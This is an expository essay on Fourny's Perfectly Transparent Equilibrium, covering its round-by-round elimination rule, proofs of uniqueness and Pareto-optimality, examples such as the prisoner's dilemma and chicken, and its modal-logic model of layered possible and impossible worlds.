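Only mutual cooperation remains, but this does not yet show that cooperating is rational. It would if deviations were unilateral. With Column's choice held fixed, Row compares the same two payoffs whether she starts from cooperation or from defection, so if one choice is wrong the other is right. If Column's choice can change with Row's, the two comparisons start from different worlds and may involve different alternatives. From mutual defection, Row compares 1 with what cooperating would have brought. From mutual cooperation, she compares 2 with what defecting would have brought, which the first comparison does not determine. In some games every outcome fails the comparison that starts from it, so none survives.

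Suppose that both players cooperate, and that Row knows it and gets 2. If she had defected, she would have got 3 if Column had still cooperated and 1 if he had defected too. By necessary knowledge of strategies, Column would have known that she was defecting, and round one showed that cooperating would then be irrational for him. Necessary rationality rules that out, so he would have defected and Row would have got 1. She is therefore right to cooperate, and the same reasoning applies to Column.

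The argument against mutual defection relies on Row's rationality and knowledge in the world where she cooperates, while the argument for cooperation relies on Column's rationality and knowledge in the world where she defects. If Row were sure only of her own rationality and knowledge, she could still rule out mutual defection, but she could hope to get 3 by defecting against a Column who didn't know she was defecting.

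The second argument is odd because it assumes that Row's defection would have led to mutual defection, which round two has just ruled out. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, handles this by having players reason one step less in the worlds they merely suppose. After two rounds of reasoning, Row judges a deviation by the outcomes that survived round one, which still include mutual defection. Without some such device, Row would have nothing to compare her payoff of 2 with.

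### The general rule

The same steps work for any finite game without ties. Let $S_0$ be the set of all strategy profiles and $S_k$ the set of those that survive round $k$. For each round, work out what every player can guarantee if only the outcomes in $S_{k-1}$ can happen:

$$m_i^{(k)}=\max_{s}\;\min_{t\,:\,(s,t)\in S_{k-1}} u_i(s,t).$$

Here $t$ again stands for a combination of the other players' strategies, and $s$ runs over those strategies of player $i$ that still have at least one outcome in $S_{k-1}$. The survivors of round $k$ are the profiles that give everybody at least this threshold:

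$$S_k=\{\sigma : u_i(\sigma)\ge m_i^{(k)} \text{ for every player } i\}.$$

In round one, every outcome is available, so the threshold is the ordinary maximin payoff and $S_1$ contains exactly the individually rational outcomes. From round two on, the players repeat the calculation without the outcomes they have already shown to be impossible. This can raise the payoff a strategy guarantees but never lower it, since the strategy's worst outcome may be one that cannot occur. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating guarantees 0 in round one and 2 in round two.

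The rule would fail without the restriction on $s$. If all the outcomes of a strategy have been eliminated, there is no worst one left, and mathematicians conventionally set the minimum of an empty set to infinity. A strategy that no rational player could use would then seem to guarantee an infinite payoff, and every outcome would fall short of it. If a round leaves no outcomes, the procedure stops.

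The Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, or PTE, is the profile, if there is one, that belongs to $S_k$ for every $k$.

Each round matches an assumption about the players, as with the deletion of dominated strategies. Fourny proves that, for $k \ge 2$, an outcome survives $k$ rounds exactly when players could reach it under necessary rationality and necessary knowledge of strategies while reasoning to depth $k$. The proof covers only models that include every choice the reasoning has not yet excluded, because omitting some could change the result.

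A game with more choices shows how the thresholds rise. In Fourny's version of the public goods game, two players have a dollar each and can put none, half or all of it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and the players split it equally regardless of who contributed. So a player who contributes a dollar gets only 75 cents of it back, and the other player gets 75 cents too.

| | Column gives 0 | Column gives 0.50 | Column gives 1 |
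|---|---|---|---|
| **Row gives 0** | 1, 1 (round 2) | 1.375, 0.875 (round 1) | 1.75, 0.75 (round 1) |
| **Row gives 0.50** | 0.875, 1.375 (round 1) | 1.25, 1.25 (round 3) | 1.625, 1.125 (round 2) |
| **Row gives 1** | 0.75, 1.75 (round 1) | 1.125, 1.625 (round 2) | 1.5, 1.5 (survives) |

A player who gives nothing keeps at least the original dollar, so the first threshold is 1 for both players. That removes the four outcomes in which one player gives something and the other gives nothing. A player who gives half can then no longer be the only contributor, and is sure of at least 1.25. Giving everything guarantees only 1.125, because the other player might give half. The second threshold is therefore 1.25, which leaves only the outcomes in which both give half or both give everything. In the third round, giving everything guarantees 1.50, so only full contribution remains. The only Nash equilibrium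 is for neither player to give anything, since each player always does better by giving less if the other's contribution stays the same.

### Why two outcomes cannot both survive

The proof that at most one outcome survives has two parts.

First, the thresholds never fall. Every outcome in $S_k$ gives player $i$ at least $m_i^{(k)}$, because that was the condition for surviving. So whichever strategy she considers next, its worst surviving payoff is at least $m_i^{(k)}$, and the best of these worst payoffs is too:

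$$m_i^{(k+1)}\ge m_i^{(k)}.$$

Hence an outcome that fails in one round never returns, and each set of survivors is contained in the one before, even though $S_k$ is defined by testing all the profiles again in every round.

Second, the set gets strictly smaller as long as it contains two or more outcomes. Any two different outcomes differ in at least one player's strategy. Suppose they differ in Row's, so at least two of her strategies, $s$ and $s'$, have surviving outcomes. For each of these strategies, take Row's worst payoff among its surviving outcomes. The two payoffs come from different outcomes and there are no ties, so one is lower. Say it is the one for $s$. Row's next threshold is at least as high as the worst payoff for $s'$, and therefore higher than the worst payoff for $s$. The outcome that gives her the worst payoff for $s$ fails the test and is eliminated.

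The proof uses the no-ties assumption only in this step. With ties, the two worst payoffs could be equal, and the procedure could stop with several outcomes left. That happens in the game where two players each get 1 if they do the same thing and 0 otherwise. Every strategy guarantees 0 and every outcome gives at least 0, so the procedure eliminates nothing.

A finite game without ties can't get stuck in this way. If it has $n$ outcomes, at most one remains after $n-1$ rounds. The last remaining outcome is never eliminated, because the thresholds then equal its own payoffs. So such a game has at most one PTE.

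The proof concerns only tables of numbers and a rule for crossing out cells, so it holds whatever one thinks about Newcomb's problem. The philosophical assumptions about possible worlds, knowledge and prediction are needed only to justify the rule. A critic who grants that a rational player would never knowingly accept less than the current threshold, in any round, must also grant that at most one outcome survives. The step to dispute is the one from round one to round two, where the players begin to rely on one another's rationality in worlds that are not actual.

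### Why the survivor is Pareto-optimal

Suppose that $\sigma$ is the PTE and that some other outcome $\tau$ Pareto-dominates it, so that $u_i(\tau)\ge u_i(\sigma)$ for every player $i$. Since $\sigma$ survives every round, $u_i(\sigma)\ge m_i^{(k)}$ for every player and every $k$. Then $u_i(\tau)\ge m_i^{(k)}$ as well, so $\tau$ also survives every round. But at most one outcome can survive every round, so no such $\tau$ exists. Fourny concludes that the PTE, when there is one, is Pareto-optimal. This holds among all the outcomes of the game, including those eliminated in round one.

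The proof also shows that if an outcome survives a round of elimination, so does every outcome that Pareto-dominates it. Nash equilibrium lacks this property. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

The PTE must also survive round one, so it gives every player at least the maximin payoff. Other outcomes can be Pareto-optimal and meet this minimum too. In the public goods game, the outcome in which Row gives half and Column gives all is Pareto-optimal and pays both players more than their maximin payoff of $1. Round two eliminates it because it pays Column $1.125, and Column could by then guarantee $1.25.

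### A game in which the players' positions differ

The procedure does not use symmetry, so it also applies to games in which the two players have different strategies and payoffs, such as the three-by-three game discussed earlier.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 8 (survives) | 1, 2 (round 1) | 4, 4 (round 1) |
| **E** | 3, 1 (round 1) | 0, 7 (round 1) | 2, 3 (round 1) |
| **F** | 7, 0 (round 1) | 8, 5 (round 2) | 5, 6 (round 2) |

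The first thresholds are the maximin payoffs, 5 for Row and 3 for Column. Only the outcomes (D, A), (F, B) and (F, C) survive. Row's strategy E has no outcomes left, so it drops out.

In round two, D guarantees Row 6, while F can lead to 8 or 5 and so guarantees only 5. Row's threshold therefore rises to 6. Each of Column's strategies has one outcome left, giving Column 8 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so Column's threshold rises to 8. The outcome (F, B) meets Row's threshold but not Column's, and (F, C) meets neither. Only (D, A) meets both, and it is the PTE.

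Row thus plays D, although F is a dominant strategy. F would give her 7 rather than 6 against A, 8 rather than 1 against B, and 5 rather than 4 against C. On the ordinary view, Row plays F and Column, anticipating this, plays C. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives them 5 and 6. Players who follow Fourny's reasoning both do better, getting 6 and 8. Row forgoes F because she does not believe she can get the 7. She would get it only if Column played A, but Column would then get 0 and, foreseeing that outcome, would not have played A.

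### Immune to being known

Fourny describes the PTE as immune to the players' knowledge of it. To illustrate, suppose someone announces an outcome of this game in advance to two players who accept both assumptions and have worked through round one.

If the announcement is F and C, Row expects 5. She also knows that if she played D, the outcome could only be D and A, which would give her 6. So she plays D, and the announcement is false. If the announcement is F and B, Row is content, but Column expects 5 and knows that playing A would give him 8. So he plays A, and this announcement is false too. As with the forecast of 3,000 cars, these outcomes cannot happen if people know about them.

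Suppose the announcement is D and A. Column expects 8, and B and C could bring him only 5 and 6, so he has no reason to change. Row expects 6. Playing F might give her 8 but guarantees only 5, so she has no sure way of doing better. The announcement therefore comes true.

Row's choice is harder to justify than Column's, because F might have given her 8. Fourny counts a player as rational if no possible change of strategy would guarantee a higher payoff, and in the model he uses for his proof, a deviation always leads to the worst surviving outcome for the player who deviates. Under that rule, F would have given Row 5, so she is right to play D. But if Column would have responded to F with B, Row would have got 8, and playing D was a mistake. Both players could then not rationally accept any one outcome of the game.

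The assumptions don't determine which of these would have happened. We have some reason to expect the 5, because if Column foresaw F, he would get 6 from C and only 5 from B. But that argument holds Row's choice fixed while Column considers his options, which Fourny's theory was supposed to avoid. This uncertainty doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because after round one defecting can lead only to mutual defection, so the worst surviving outcome is also the only one.

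Removing an outcome therefore shows that some player would be irrational to accept it, however the others would have responded within the assumptions, whereas an outcome's survival shows only that there is *some* way for the others to respond that makes everyone's choice rational. The claim that at most one outcome survives needs only the first result. Advice to play the surviving strategy needs the second, and following it in this game requires Row to expect the less favorable response.

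A Nash equilibrium is also immune to being known, but for players who believe in unilateral deviations, meaning that each thinks the other's choice would have been the same if they had chosen differently. If two such players are told that the outcome will be F and C, neither will want to change, but if they are told that it will be D and A, Row will switch to F, expecting 7.

### How often both players gain

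The three-by-three game shows the PTE at its best. Felipe Sulser found it by filtering a sample of games for his master's thesis. It is a social dilemma, here meaning that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium and exactly one other outcome that is better for everybody. Fourny notes that even in games of this type, the PTE need not be the outcome that improves on the Nash equilibrium.

Sometimes the two theories agree. In one of his smaller games, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right.

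| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 2 (round 1) | 2, 3 (survives) |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 (round 1) | 1, 1 (round 2) |

Both thresholds start at 1, since Row can guarantee 1 by playing bottom and Column can guarantee 1 by playing right. These thresholds eliminate every outcome in the left column. Row can then guarantee 2 by playing top, which leaves (top, right) as the PTE. This outcome is also the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, because right is always better for Column and top is Row's best reply to right.

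In other games, one player does worse than in the Nash equilibrium. Another of Fourny's three-by-three games has a single Nash equilibrium, which gives Row 9, her highest payoff in the game, and Column 7. The elimination takes three rounds and leaves a different outcome, which gives Row 7 and Column 9. Round two eliminates the equilibrium because by then Column has a strategy that guarantees him 8. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so the theorem does not rank one above the other. Row has a dominant strategy in this game as well, but here she does worse by giving it up.

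## When no outcome survives, and why ties and order matter

The uniqueness proof shows that at most one outcome survives, so there may be none. No outcome survives in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each can go straight or swerve.

| | Column goes straight | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes straight** | 0, 0 (round 1) | 3, 1 (round 2) |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 3 (round 2) | 2, 2 (round 2) |

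The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with 0 and 1 swapped. A player facing an aggressive opponent now does better by giving way than by retaliating.

A driver who swerves gets at least 1, so both drivers' thresholds start at 1, and round one removes the crash. If Row then goes straight, Column would have foreseen it and, being rational, would have swerved. Going straight therefore guarantees Row 3, while swerving still guarantees only 1, so Row's threshold rises to 3. By the same reasoning, so does Column's. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so round two removes all the remaining outcomes.

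The procedure has to stop once a round leaves no outcomes, because the maximum of an empty set is minus infinity by convention. In a further round, every outcome would exceed that threshold, and all four outcomes of chicken would return. The PTE would be the same either way, because an outcome must survive every round to be the PTE, and none in chicken survives round two.

### What an empty result means

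Fourny concludes that in each of the three remaining outcomes, at least one driver would have acted irrationally under the paper's assumptions. If Row goes straight and Column swerves, Column gets 1 but could have had 3 by going straight, because Row would have foreseen this and swerved. If both swerve, each could have had 3 by going straight, for the same reason. Chicken thus resembles Dupuy's bubble that everyone expects to burst in June, because whatever the forecast, somebody who heard it would make it false.

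So the two assumptions cannot both hold in this game. Fourny points out that this is still a result, since it shows that the game has no equilibrium under his assumptions. This is informative about the assumptions, but it doesn't help the drivers decide what to do.

Requiring only that the players *believe* the assumptions doesn't help either. Suppose both players believe them and stop reasoning once they work out that going straight guarantees 3. They both go straight and crash, the one outcome they had ruled out at the start. If they reason further, they discover that their beliefs are inconsistent, and they can no longer predict each other by deducing the game's only possible outcome.

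Other theories give an answer, though not always a useful one. Hofstadter's superrational drivers both swerve, because each assumes that the other will make the same choice, so going straight would mean a crash. Fourny's drivers instead assume that the other would have foreseen their choice and responded rationally, which means swerving if they go straight. Chicken also has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, each with one driver going straight and the other swerving. Nothing in the game favors one over the other, so drivers who each aim for the equilibrium they prefer will crash too. The difficulty does not arise in Fourny's theory for games played in turns, where exactly one outcome always survives.

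### Removing everything at once

Chicken has no surviving outcome only because round two applies both players' thresholds at the same time. If we apply only Row's threshold of 3 in that round, the only outcome left is the one in which she goes straight and Column swerves. Column's threshold then falls to 1, his payoff in that outcome, so the outcome meets his threshold too and survives. If we apply only Column's threshold in round two, the opposite outcome survives.

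Applying one player's threshold at a time would always leave an outcome, because the threshold is the payoff of some outcome that is still available, and that outcome passes the test. If the players' tests alternated, exactly one outcome would eventually remain in any finite game without ties, but which one could depend on whose test came first.

The order can matter even when there is a PTE. An example is Fourny's game in which the PTE gives Row less than the Nash equilibrium does.

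| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 (round 1) | 2, 2 (round 1) | 3, 4 (round 1) |
| **Middle** | 4, 5 (round 1) | 6, 8 (round 3) | 7, 9 (survives) |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 (round 2) | 8, 3 (round 1) | 9, 7 (round 2) |

The table shows the usual procedure, with thresholds of 5 and 4, then 6 and 8, then 6 and 9. The tests could instead alternate, starting with Row's.

1. Row's threshold is 5. This removes the top row and (middle, left), but it leaves (bottom, center), which gives Row 8 and Column only 3.
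2. Column's threshold is 7, which he can guarantee by playing right. Center guarantees him only 3, because (bottom, center) is still there. His test removes that outcome and (bottom, left).
3. Bottom now guarantees Row 9, so her threshold is 9, and only (bottom, right) survives.

This is the Nash equilibrium. Starting with Column's test instead leads to the PTE.

Fourny removes all ruled-out outcomes at once because the players should use everything they learned in the previous round. An outcome that stays too long can raise a threshold by mistake and eliminate outcomes that should have survived. In the example, both assumptions rule out (bottom, center) from the start, because Column can guarantee 4. If Column had taken this into account, he would have known that center guarantees him 8 and rejected (bottom, right) before Row could rely on it.

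This is a good reason not to let one player's reasoning lag behind the other's. Both players reason perfectly and know the same game, so neither should have to wait for the other. This is especially clear in chicken, where the drivers' positions are identical. Any argument that Row will go straight and Column will swerve works equally well with the names exchanged, so the drivers can't use it to reach the same answer.

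It is less clear that the rule follows from the two assumptions. The order in which we draw conclusions doesn't matter in ordinary deduction, or when we delete strictly dominated strategies from a finite game. Here it matters because each argument for removing an outcome relies on another outcome being possible. Column rejects (3, 1) because he could have had (1, 3), and Row rejects (1, 3) because she could have had (3, 1), so each argument removes the outcome on which the other depends. Fourny's rule accepts both arguments because both outcomes were available when the round began. Players can therefore rely on an outcome that is eliminated in the same round, but not on one that was eliminated earlier. This treats the players equally, but it is an additional rule about how they reason in steps.

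### Ties

Ties can stall the procedure. In a game where two players each get 1 for matching choices and 0 otherwise, four outcomes survive, so uniqueness is lost. Two of them give both players 0, so Pareto-optimality is no longer guaranteed either.

The same thing happens in a game with an obvious solution. Fourny describes two people who each choose sushi or pizza. They get 2 each if both choose pizza, 1 each if both choose sushi, and 0 each if they choose differently. Neither choice guarantees more than 0, so the procedure removes no outcomes.

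A game with ties can still have exactly one surviving outcome. In another of Fourny's examples, which has many tied payoffs, two firms each set a price of 2, 4 or 6. The firm with the lower price gets all the sales, and firms with equal prices share them. A firm that charges 2 is sure to earn at least 1. If the prices differ, the firm with the higher price earns nothing, so round one removes all those outcomes. Round two leaves only the outcome in which both firms charge 6.

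Fourny's remedy of adding a little noise works well for the two people choosing a meal. Whatever the noise, they both still do best when they both choose pizza. An outcome that is best for everyone can never fall below anyone's threshold, so it always survives, and by the uniqueness proof it is the only outcome that does.

The remedy works less well in the first game, where the two ways of matching are equally good. If the noise makes both players slightly prefer the same one, that one survives. If it makes them prefer different ones, the game becomes a version of the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to be together but disagree about where to go, and which has no PTE. If the noise is independent for each player and equally likely to favor either option, no outcome survives half the time.

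Matching pennies, in which Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ, is a harder test. Without noise, each player can lose with either side, so all four outcomes survive. Suppose instead that Row slightly prefers winning with heads to winning with tails, and losing with tails to losing with heads, while Column ranks the outcomes in the opposite order.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
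|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 4, 1 (round 1) | 1, 4 (round 1) |
| **Row shows tails** | 2, 3 (survives) | 3, 2 (round 2) |

Both thresholds start at 2, since each player can guarantee 2 by showing tails. Round one removes both outcomes in which Row shows heads. Row can then only show tails, so Column can guarantee 3 by showing heads.

Swapping Row's 4 and 3, and Column's 1 and 2, changes only which of her two victories Row likes better and which of his two defeats Column dislikes more. The thresholds again start at 2, but round one now removes both outcomes in which Column shows tails. Row can then guarantee 3 by showing heads, so the outcome in which both show heads survives, and this time Row wins.

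The same thing happens however we break the ties. Round one always removes each player's worse defeat, which leaves one defeat for each player. The two remaining outcomes differ in only one player's choice, and that player wins. If the noise is independent and symmetric, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to survive.

So noise always produces an answer in matching pennies, but the noise alone determines what it is. If the players are betting a dollar, a difference of one cent in how they value two defeats can decide who gets it. It would be more cautious to break the ties in every possible way and accept an outcome only if it survives each time. Pizza does, but no outcome of matching pennies does.

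### Why players may not toss coins

To allow the mixed strategies that he excludes, Fourny would have to change his theory substantially.

One obstacle is that Fourny treats payoffs as ordinal. In chicken with the payoffs above, each driver goes straight with probability 1/2 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Replacing both 3s with 1000 leaves the order of the outcomes and the steps of Fourny's procedure unchanged, but it raises that probability to 998/999.

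Suppose that the payoffs also record how much better one outcome is than another. In matching pennies for a stake of 1, let Row show heads with probability $p$ and Column with probability $q$. Row's average payoff is

$$(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

and Column's is the negative of this. Each player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin, so an outcome survives only if it gives both players exactly 0. That is the case whenever at least one of them tosses a fair coin, whatever the other does. Infinitely many profiles therefore survive, all with the same payoffs, so later rounds can't separate them. Adding noise to the four original payoffs would not remove the difficulty in general, because different mixtures can still give the same average.

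It is also unclear what perfect prediction would mean when Row tosses a coin. If Column foresees how the coin will land, tossing it gives her no protection. If he foresees only the probabilities, he doesn't know which side she will show, which violates the second assumption, that each player knows what the others choose. One could weaken that assumption so that players need to know only the probabilities, but then they would no longer foresee the outcome.

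### How often an outcome survives

Two players with two strategies each can rank the four outcomes without ties in $4!\times4!=576$ ways. Of the resulting games, 516 (about 90 percent) have a PTE. The other 60 include chicken and the battle of the sexes.

For games where each player has three strategies, Fourny used a computer. There are about 3.66 billion such games if we ignore the order in which the strategies are listed, so he worked with a random sample. Fourny and Sulser (2021) describe the sampling in *Data on the existence ratio and social utility of Nash equilibria*. For each player, they put the numbers 0 to 8 in random order and assigned them to the nine outcomes, which rules out ties and makes every pair of rankings equally likely. They could draw the same game more than once.

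About 137 million of about 204 million games, or 67 percent, had a PTE. In an earlier version of his paper, Fourny reported about 9 million out of 12 million, or 75 percent. In samples this large, chance would produce a difference of only a small fraction of a percentage point, and rounding does not fully explain the rest. The 67 percent figure is better to use because it comes from the larger sample and the method and data are public.

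Felipe Sulser did much of this work for his 2019 master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *A data-driven exploration of non-Nashian game theory*. To begin mapping theories that do without unilateral deviations, he solved large collections of games and compared the results. He found several counterexamples that Fourny uses. He also confirmed, on a very large number of games in which the players' positions are identical, that the PTE, when it exists, coincides with Hofstadter's solution.

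Fourny also sorted the games by how closely the two players' interests agree, using the correlation between their payoffs. The correlation is 1 if they rank all the outcomes identically and −1 if they rank them in exactly opposite order. At every level of correlation, more games had a PTE than had exactly one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Below about −0.3, more games had a PTE than had any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. As the correlation approaches 1, the share with a PTE approaches 100 percent, because players who rank the outcomes identically have the same favorite.

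The comparison counts only pure strategies. With mixed strategies, each of these games has a Nash equilibrium, although often more than one. Games with random payoffs also aren't typical of the games people play. Chicken is among the most widely studied games in the field, but the sample gives it no more weight than any other arrangement of payoffs.

Fourny used a second sample, of 100,000 games with four players and three strategies each, to compare social welfare under the PTE and the Nash equilibrium. He measured welfare by multiplying the players' average payoff by a factor that falls as their payoffs become more unequal. The PTE did better on average, but he included the PTE wherever it existed and the Nash equilibrium wherever it was unique, so the two averages come from different sets of games. The measure also adds up payoffs and compares them across players, which is not valid for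 ordinal payoffs.

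## The logic of the argument: possible and impossible worlds

Fourny's case for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma depends on what Row would have got if she had defected. But if mutual cooperation is the only possible outcome, no possible world contains a defection, so it is unclear what "if she had defected" refers to.

Lewis's theory of counterfactuals gives an unhelpful answer here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains, the theory makes any counterfactual about something impossible automatically true, because there is no world in which it could fail. So it is true that Row would have got 1 by defecting, but also that she would have got 3, or a million. Many philosophers reject this. Nobody can square the circle, yet it seems true that if Thomas Hobbes had done so, mathematicians would have been amazed, and false that they would not have been.

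Probabilities raise the same problem. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) avoids it by considering only agents with imperfect knowledge, who give every option at least a small probability. Fourny cannot do this because his players know the outcome in every world. Instead, he limits how far they have reasoned in the worlds they merely suppose.

### Layers of worlds

Models of knowledge usually imply that people know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of avoiding this. In one, people may consider worlds where the laws of logic fail. Fourny follows this approach and uses two kinds of strange world.

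The logician Saul Kripke introduced the milder kind, called non-normal worlds, in 1965. In a non-normal world, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual, but nothing is necessary and everything is possible. "It is raining or it is not" is true there, but "necessarily, it is raining or it is not" is false. Veikko Rantala's impossible worlds, from 1982, are less constrained. The modeller gives each sentence a truth value separately, so "it is raining" and "it is not raining" can both be true.

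Fourny arranges these worlds in layers. In layer 0, every world is impossible in Rantala's sense. The possible worlds of layer 1 are Kripke's non-normal worlds, where the players know the outcome and choose rationally but have not yet ruled anything out. From layer 2 upward, the possible worlds are ordinary, and the players know which outcomes the reasoning has excluded in the layer below. When a player in layer $k$ imagines choosing differently, she imagines a world in layer $k-1$, where everyone has reasoned one step less.

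The model distinguishes knowledge from logical possibility. Row knows the outcome, so she can rule out every world except her own. But she may still regard some of the others as logically possible, because knowing that something is false differs from knowing that it is impossible. She can compare her choice with what happens in those worlds.

The test of rationality is the same as before, except that it now covers only logically possible alternatives. If $u_i(w)$ is player $i$'s payoff in $w$, and $f(w,A)$ is again the nearest world in which she chooses $A$, the test is

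$$u_i(w)\;\ge\;u_i(f(w,A))\quad\text{for every } A \text{ such that } f(w,A) \text{ counts as possible in } w.$$

In layer 1 every world counts as possible, including those of layer 0. In higher layers only the logically possible worlds count.

In the model that Fourny uses for his proofs, the nearest world is the worst one for the player who deviates. Suppose she is in layer $k$ and considers the strategy $s$. Among the outcomes that contain $s$ and survived round $k-1$, the nearest world has the one that pays her least:

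$$f(w,s)=\big((s,t^*),\,k-1\big),\qquad t^*=\arg\min_{t\,:\,(s,t)\in S_{k-1}}u_i(s,t).$$

Here $t^*$ is the combination of the others' strategies that minimizes her payoff. If no outcome containing $s$ has survived, the nearest world is an impossible one in layer $k-1$, in which the others choose as before.

### The prisoner's dilemma, layer by layer

In this game the layers look as follows. A dash marks an impossible world.

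| | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Column cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 3 and above** | possible | – | – | – |
| **Layer 2** | possible | – | – | – |
| **Layer 1** | possible | – | – | possible |
| **Layer 0** | – | – | – | – |

In layer 1, the players compare their payoffs with those of layer 0, where anything can happen. This excludes the same two outcomes as round one. Mutual defection survives because it gives each player 1, while cooperating would have given 0 in the worst case. Mutual cooperation also survives.

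The comparisons in layer 2 are the same as those in round two, and they exclude mutual defection. When both players cooperate, Row compares her payoff of 2 with the 1 she gets in the layer-1 world where both defect, so she does better by cooperating.

For a player in layer 2, "had she defected" refers to mutual defection in layer 1. That world is possible, but the players in it have reasoned less. Column has to drop to layer 1 with Row because in layer 2 he has no rational reply to her defection. Cooperating would get him 0, and the players have already excluded mutual defection.

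Row's drop makes some sense, since a person who defects may have stopped thinking a step too early. It is harder to explain why Column would have stopped early too. Fourny compares the levels to the steps of a machine that computes the equilibrium. On that reading, layer 1 is an earlier stage of a calculation that both players carry out. This explains why they drop together, but it also makes it doubtful that layer 1 is what would really have happened if Row had defected.

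### Matching rounds with layers

The layers make the depth of reasoning precise in Fourny's theorem about the rounds of removal. An outcome survives round $k$ exactly when at least one model with full support has a possible world of layer $k$ in which the outcome occurs under his two assumptions. These assumptions need only hold in layer 1, but must be necessary from layer 2 upward. Full support excludes models with too few worlds.

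In one half of the proof, Fourny builds the worst-case model to show that every survivor can occur. A survivor gives each player at least the threshold, and therefore at least the worst payoff of any alternative, so no player regrets their choice.

For the other half, suppose that the players are rational in some world of layer $k$. If a player had deviated, she would have received at least the worst surviving payoff of the strategy she switched to, whichever world resulted. Because she is rational, her actual payoff is at least as high as her payoff from deviating, so it meets the threshold. This half works for any rule about the nearest world, provided that the model has full support.

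### How much full support contributes

Full support means that a model must include every outcome the players could rationally reach at a given level of reasoning. Much of the argument depends on this condition.

Suppose mutual defection is the only possible outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in every layer. In layer 1, defecting is rational because cooperating might have brought 0. From layer 2 upward, cooperating is impossible, so nobody has an alternative with a higher payoff. The players are therefore rational and know the outcome in every possible world, so both of Fourny's assumptions hold even though the players defect.

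Someone who believes in unilateral deviations would build exactly this model. If Column's choice would have stayed the same had Row defected, mutual cooperation is not rational even in layer 1, because Row would have got 3 by defecting, and so only mutual defection is left.

The same construction works for any individually rational outcome of any game if we make it the only possible outcome in every layer. It passes the worst-case test in layer 1, and in higher layers there is no other possible outcome to compare it with. In chicken, we can do this with each of the three outcomes other than the crash. Each of these models has only one possible outcome, but the modeller chooses which. Without full support, then, the two assumptions require no more than individual rationality, which round one already gives, so every later round depends on full support.

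The later rounds are not arbitrary, because full support requires players to treat an outcome as possible until their own reasoning excludes it. In the model where both players always defect, by contrast, they treat cooperation as impossible because the modeller left out some worlds, although nothing in the game or in the two assumptions excludes it.

Fourny describes the condition as a weak form of free will, since the players can pick any strategy they believe is logically possible. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (2021) defines non-Nashian free choice in a similar way. A choice is free in this sense if, for every available option, there is some history in which the agent takes it. Physicists working on quantum foundations also call this full support. The condition in the earlier paper is weaker in one respect, because from layer 1 upward it covers only the options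 the reasoning has not yet excluded.

But full support also determines how the other players would have responded, which has little to do with free choice. In the three-by-three game where (D, A) survives, Row is right to play D only if Column would have answered F with C rather than B.

There is no model with full support in which Column answers with B. Because the worst-case model makes D and A rational in layer 2, every model with full support must contain a layer-2 world with this outcome in which both players are rational. Row is rational in that world only if F would have given her 5. Full support thus brings in the less favorable response whenever a surviving outcome depends on it. Anyone who thinks Column would have chosen B has to reject full support itself, not just Fourny's particular model.

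Full support therefore amounts to a cautious rule for excluding outcomes. Players exclude an outcome only if somebody would be irrational to accept it under *every* pattern of responses that is still open, and they treat every other outcome as a real possibility in the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation survives layer 1 under this rule and is then the reason to reject mutual defection in layer 2.

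The definition contains a small error. As written, it requires every outcome to occur in some logically possible world. The worst-case model does not meet this requirement, because outcomes that are not individually rational occur only in its impossible worlds. Requiring every outcome to occur in some world, possible or impossible, would be enough, and the theorems would still hold.

### Rational for lack of an alternative

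From layer 3 onward, Row has no alternative to cooperating, because she defects in no possible world in layer 2. She is still rational by Fourny's definition, since no possible deviation would have given her a higher payoff. Fourny acknowledges that this happens at all sufficiently high levels. But the PTE has to pass the rationality test at every level, so at most of them its players count as rational only because they have no alternative.

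This would allow bad outcomes if the definition of rationality were the only condition. In a layer 3 world where Row defects and Column cooperates, Row gets 3 and would have got 2 by cooperating, so she is rational. Column gets 0, the worst payoff in the game, but he also counts as rational because he has no alternative, since he doesn't defect in any possible world of layer 2.

A separate clause in Fourny's definition of the levels rules this outcome out, because it allows an outcome to be possible in one layer only if it is also possible in the layer below. The outcome gives Column 0, and it failed in layer 1, where he could still have defected and got at least 1, so it can't return in layer 3. The clause is reasonable because a player who has proved something does not forget it by reasoning further.

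The clause also lets Fourny reply to the objection, because an outcome that survives must have passed the lower layers too, where the players did have alternatives. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can still defect at layer 2, but cooperating gives them a higher payoff, and mutual cooperation is the only outcome that passes. The higher layers therefore add nothing to the case for cooperating.

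In other games the real comparisons are spread over several layers. In the game where Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right, round one removes every outcome on the left. In layer 2, Row can still compare top with bottom, but Column has no alternative to right. His only real comparison is in layer 1, where right gives him 3 and left might have given him 0. So the reply shows that the survivor beat each alternative in some layer, but above layer 1 there may be no single layer in which it beat them all.

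Fourny could avoid much of the problem by ordering the worlds differently. Philosophers who accept impossible worlds often assume that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports apparent counterexamples. For example, a world just like ours, except that one T-shirt is both white all over and black all over, may seem nearer than a possible world with very different laws of physics. Fourny also gives up the assumption, but for a different reason. In his models, an impossible world one layer down is nearer than a possible world two layers down.

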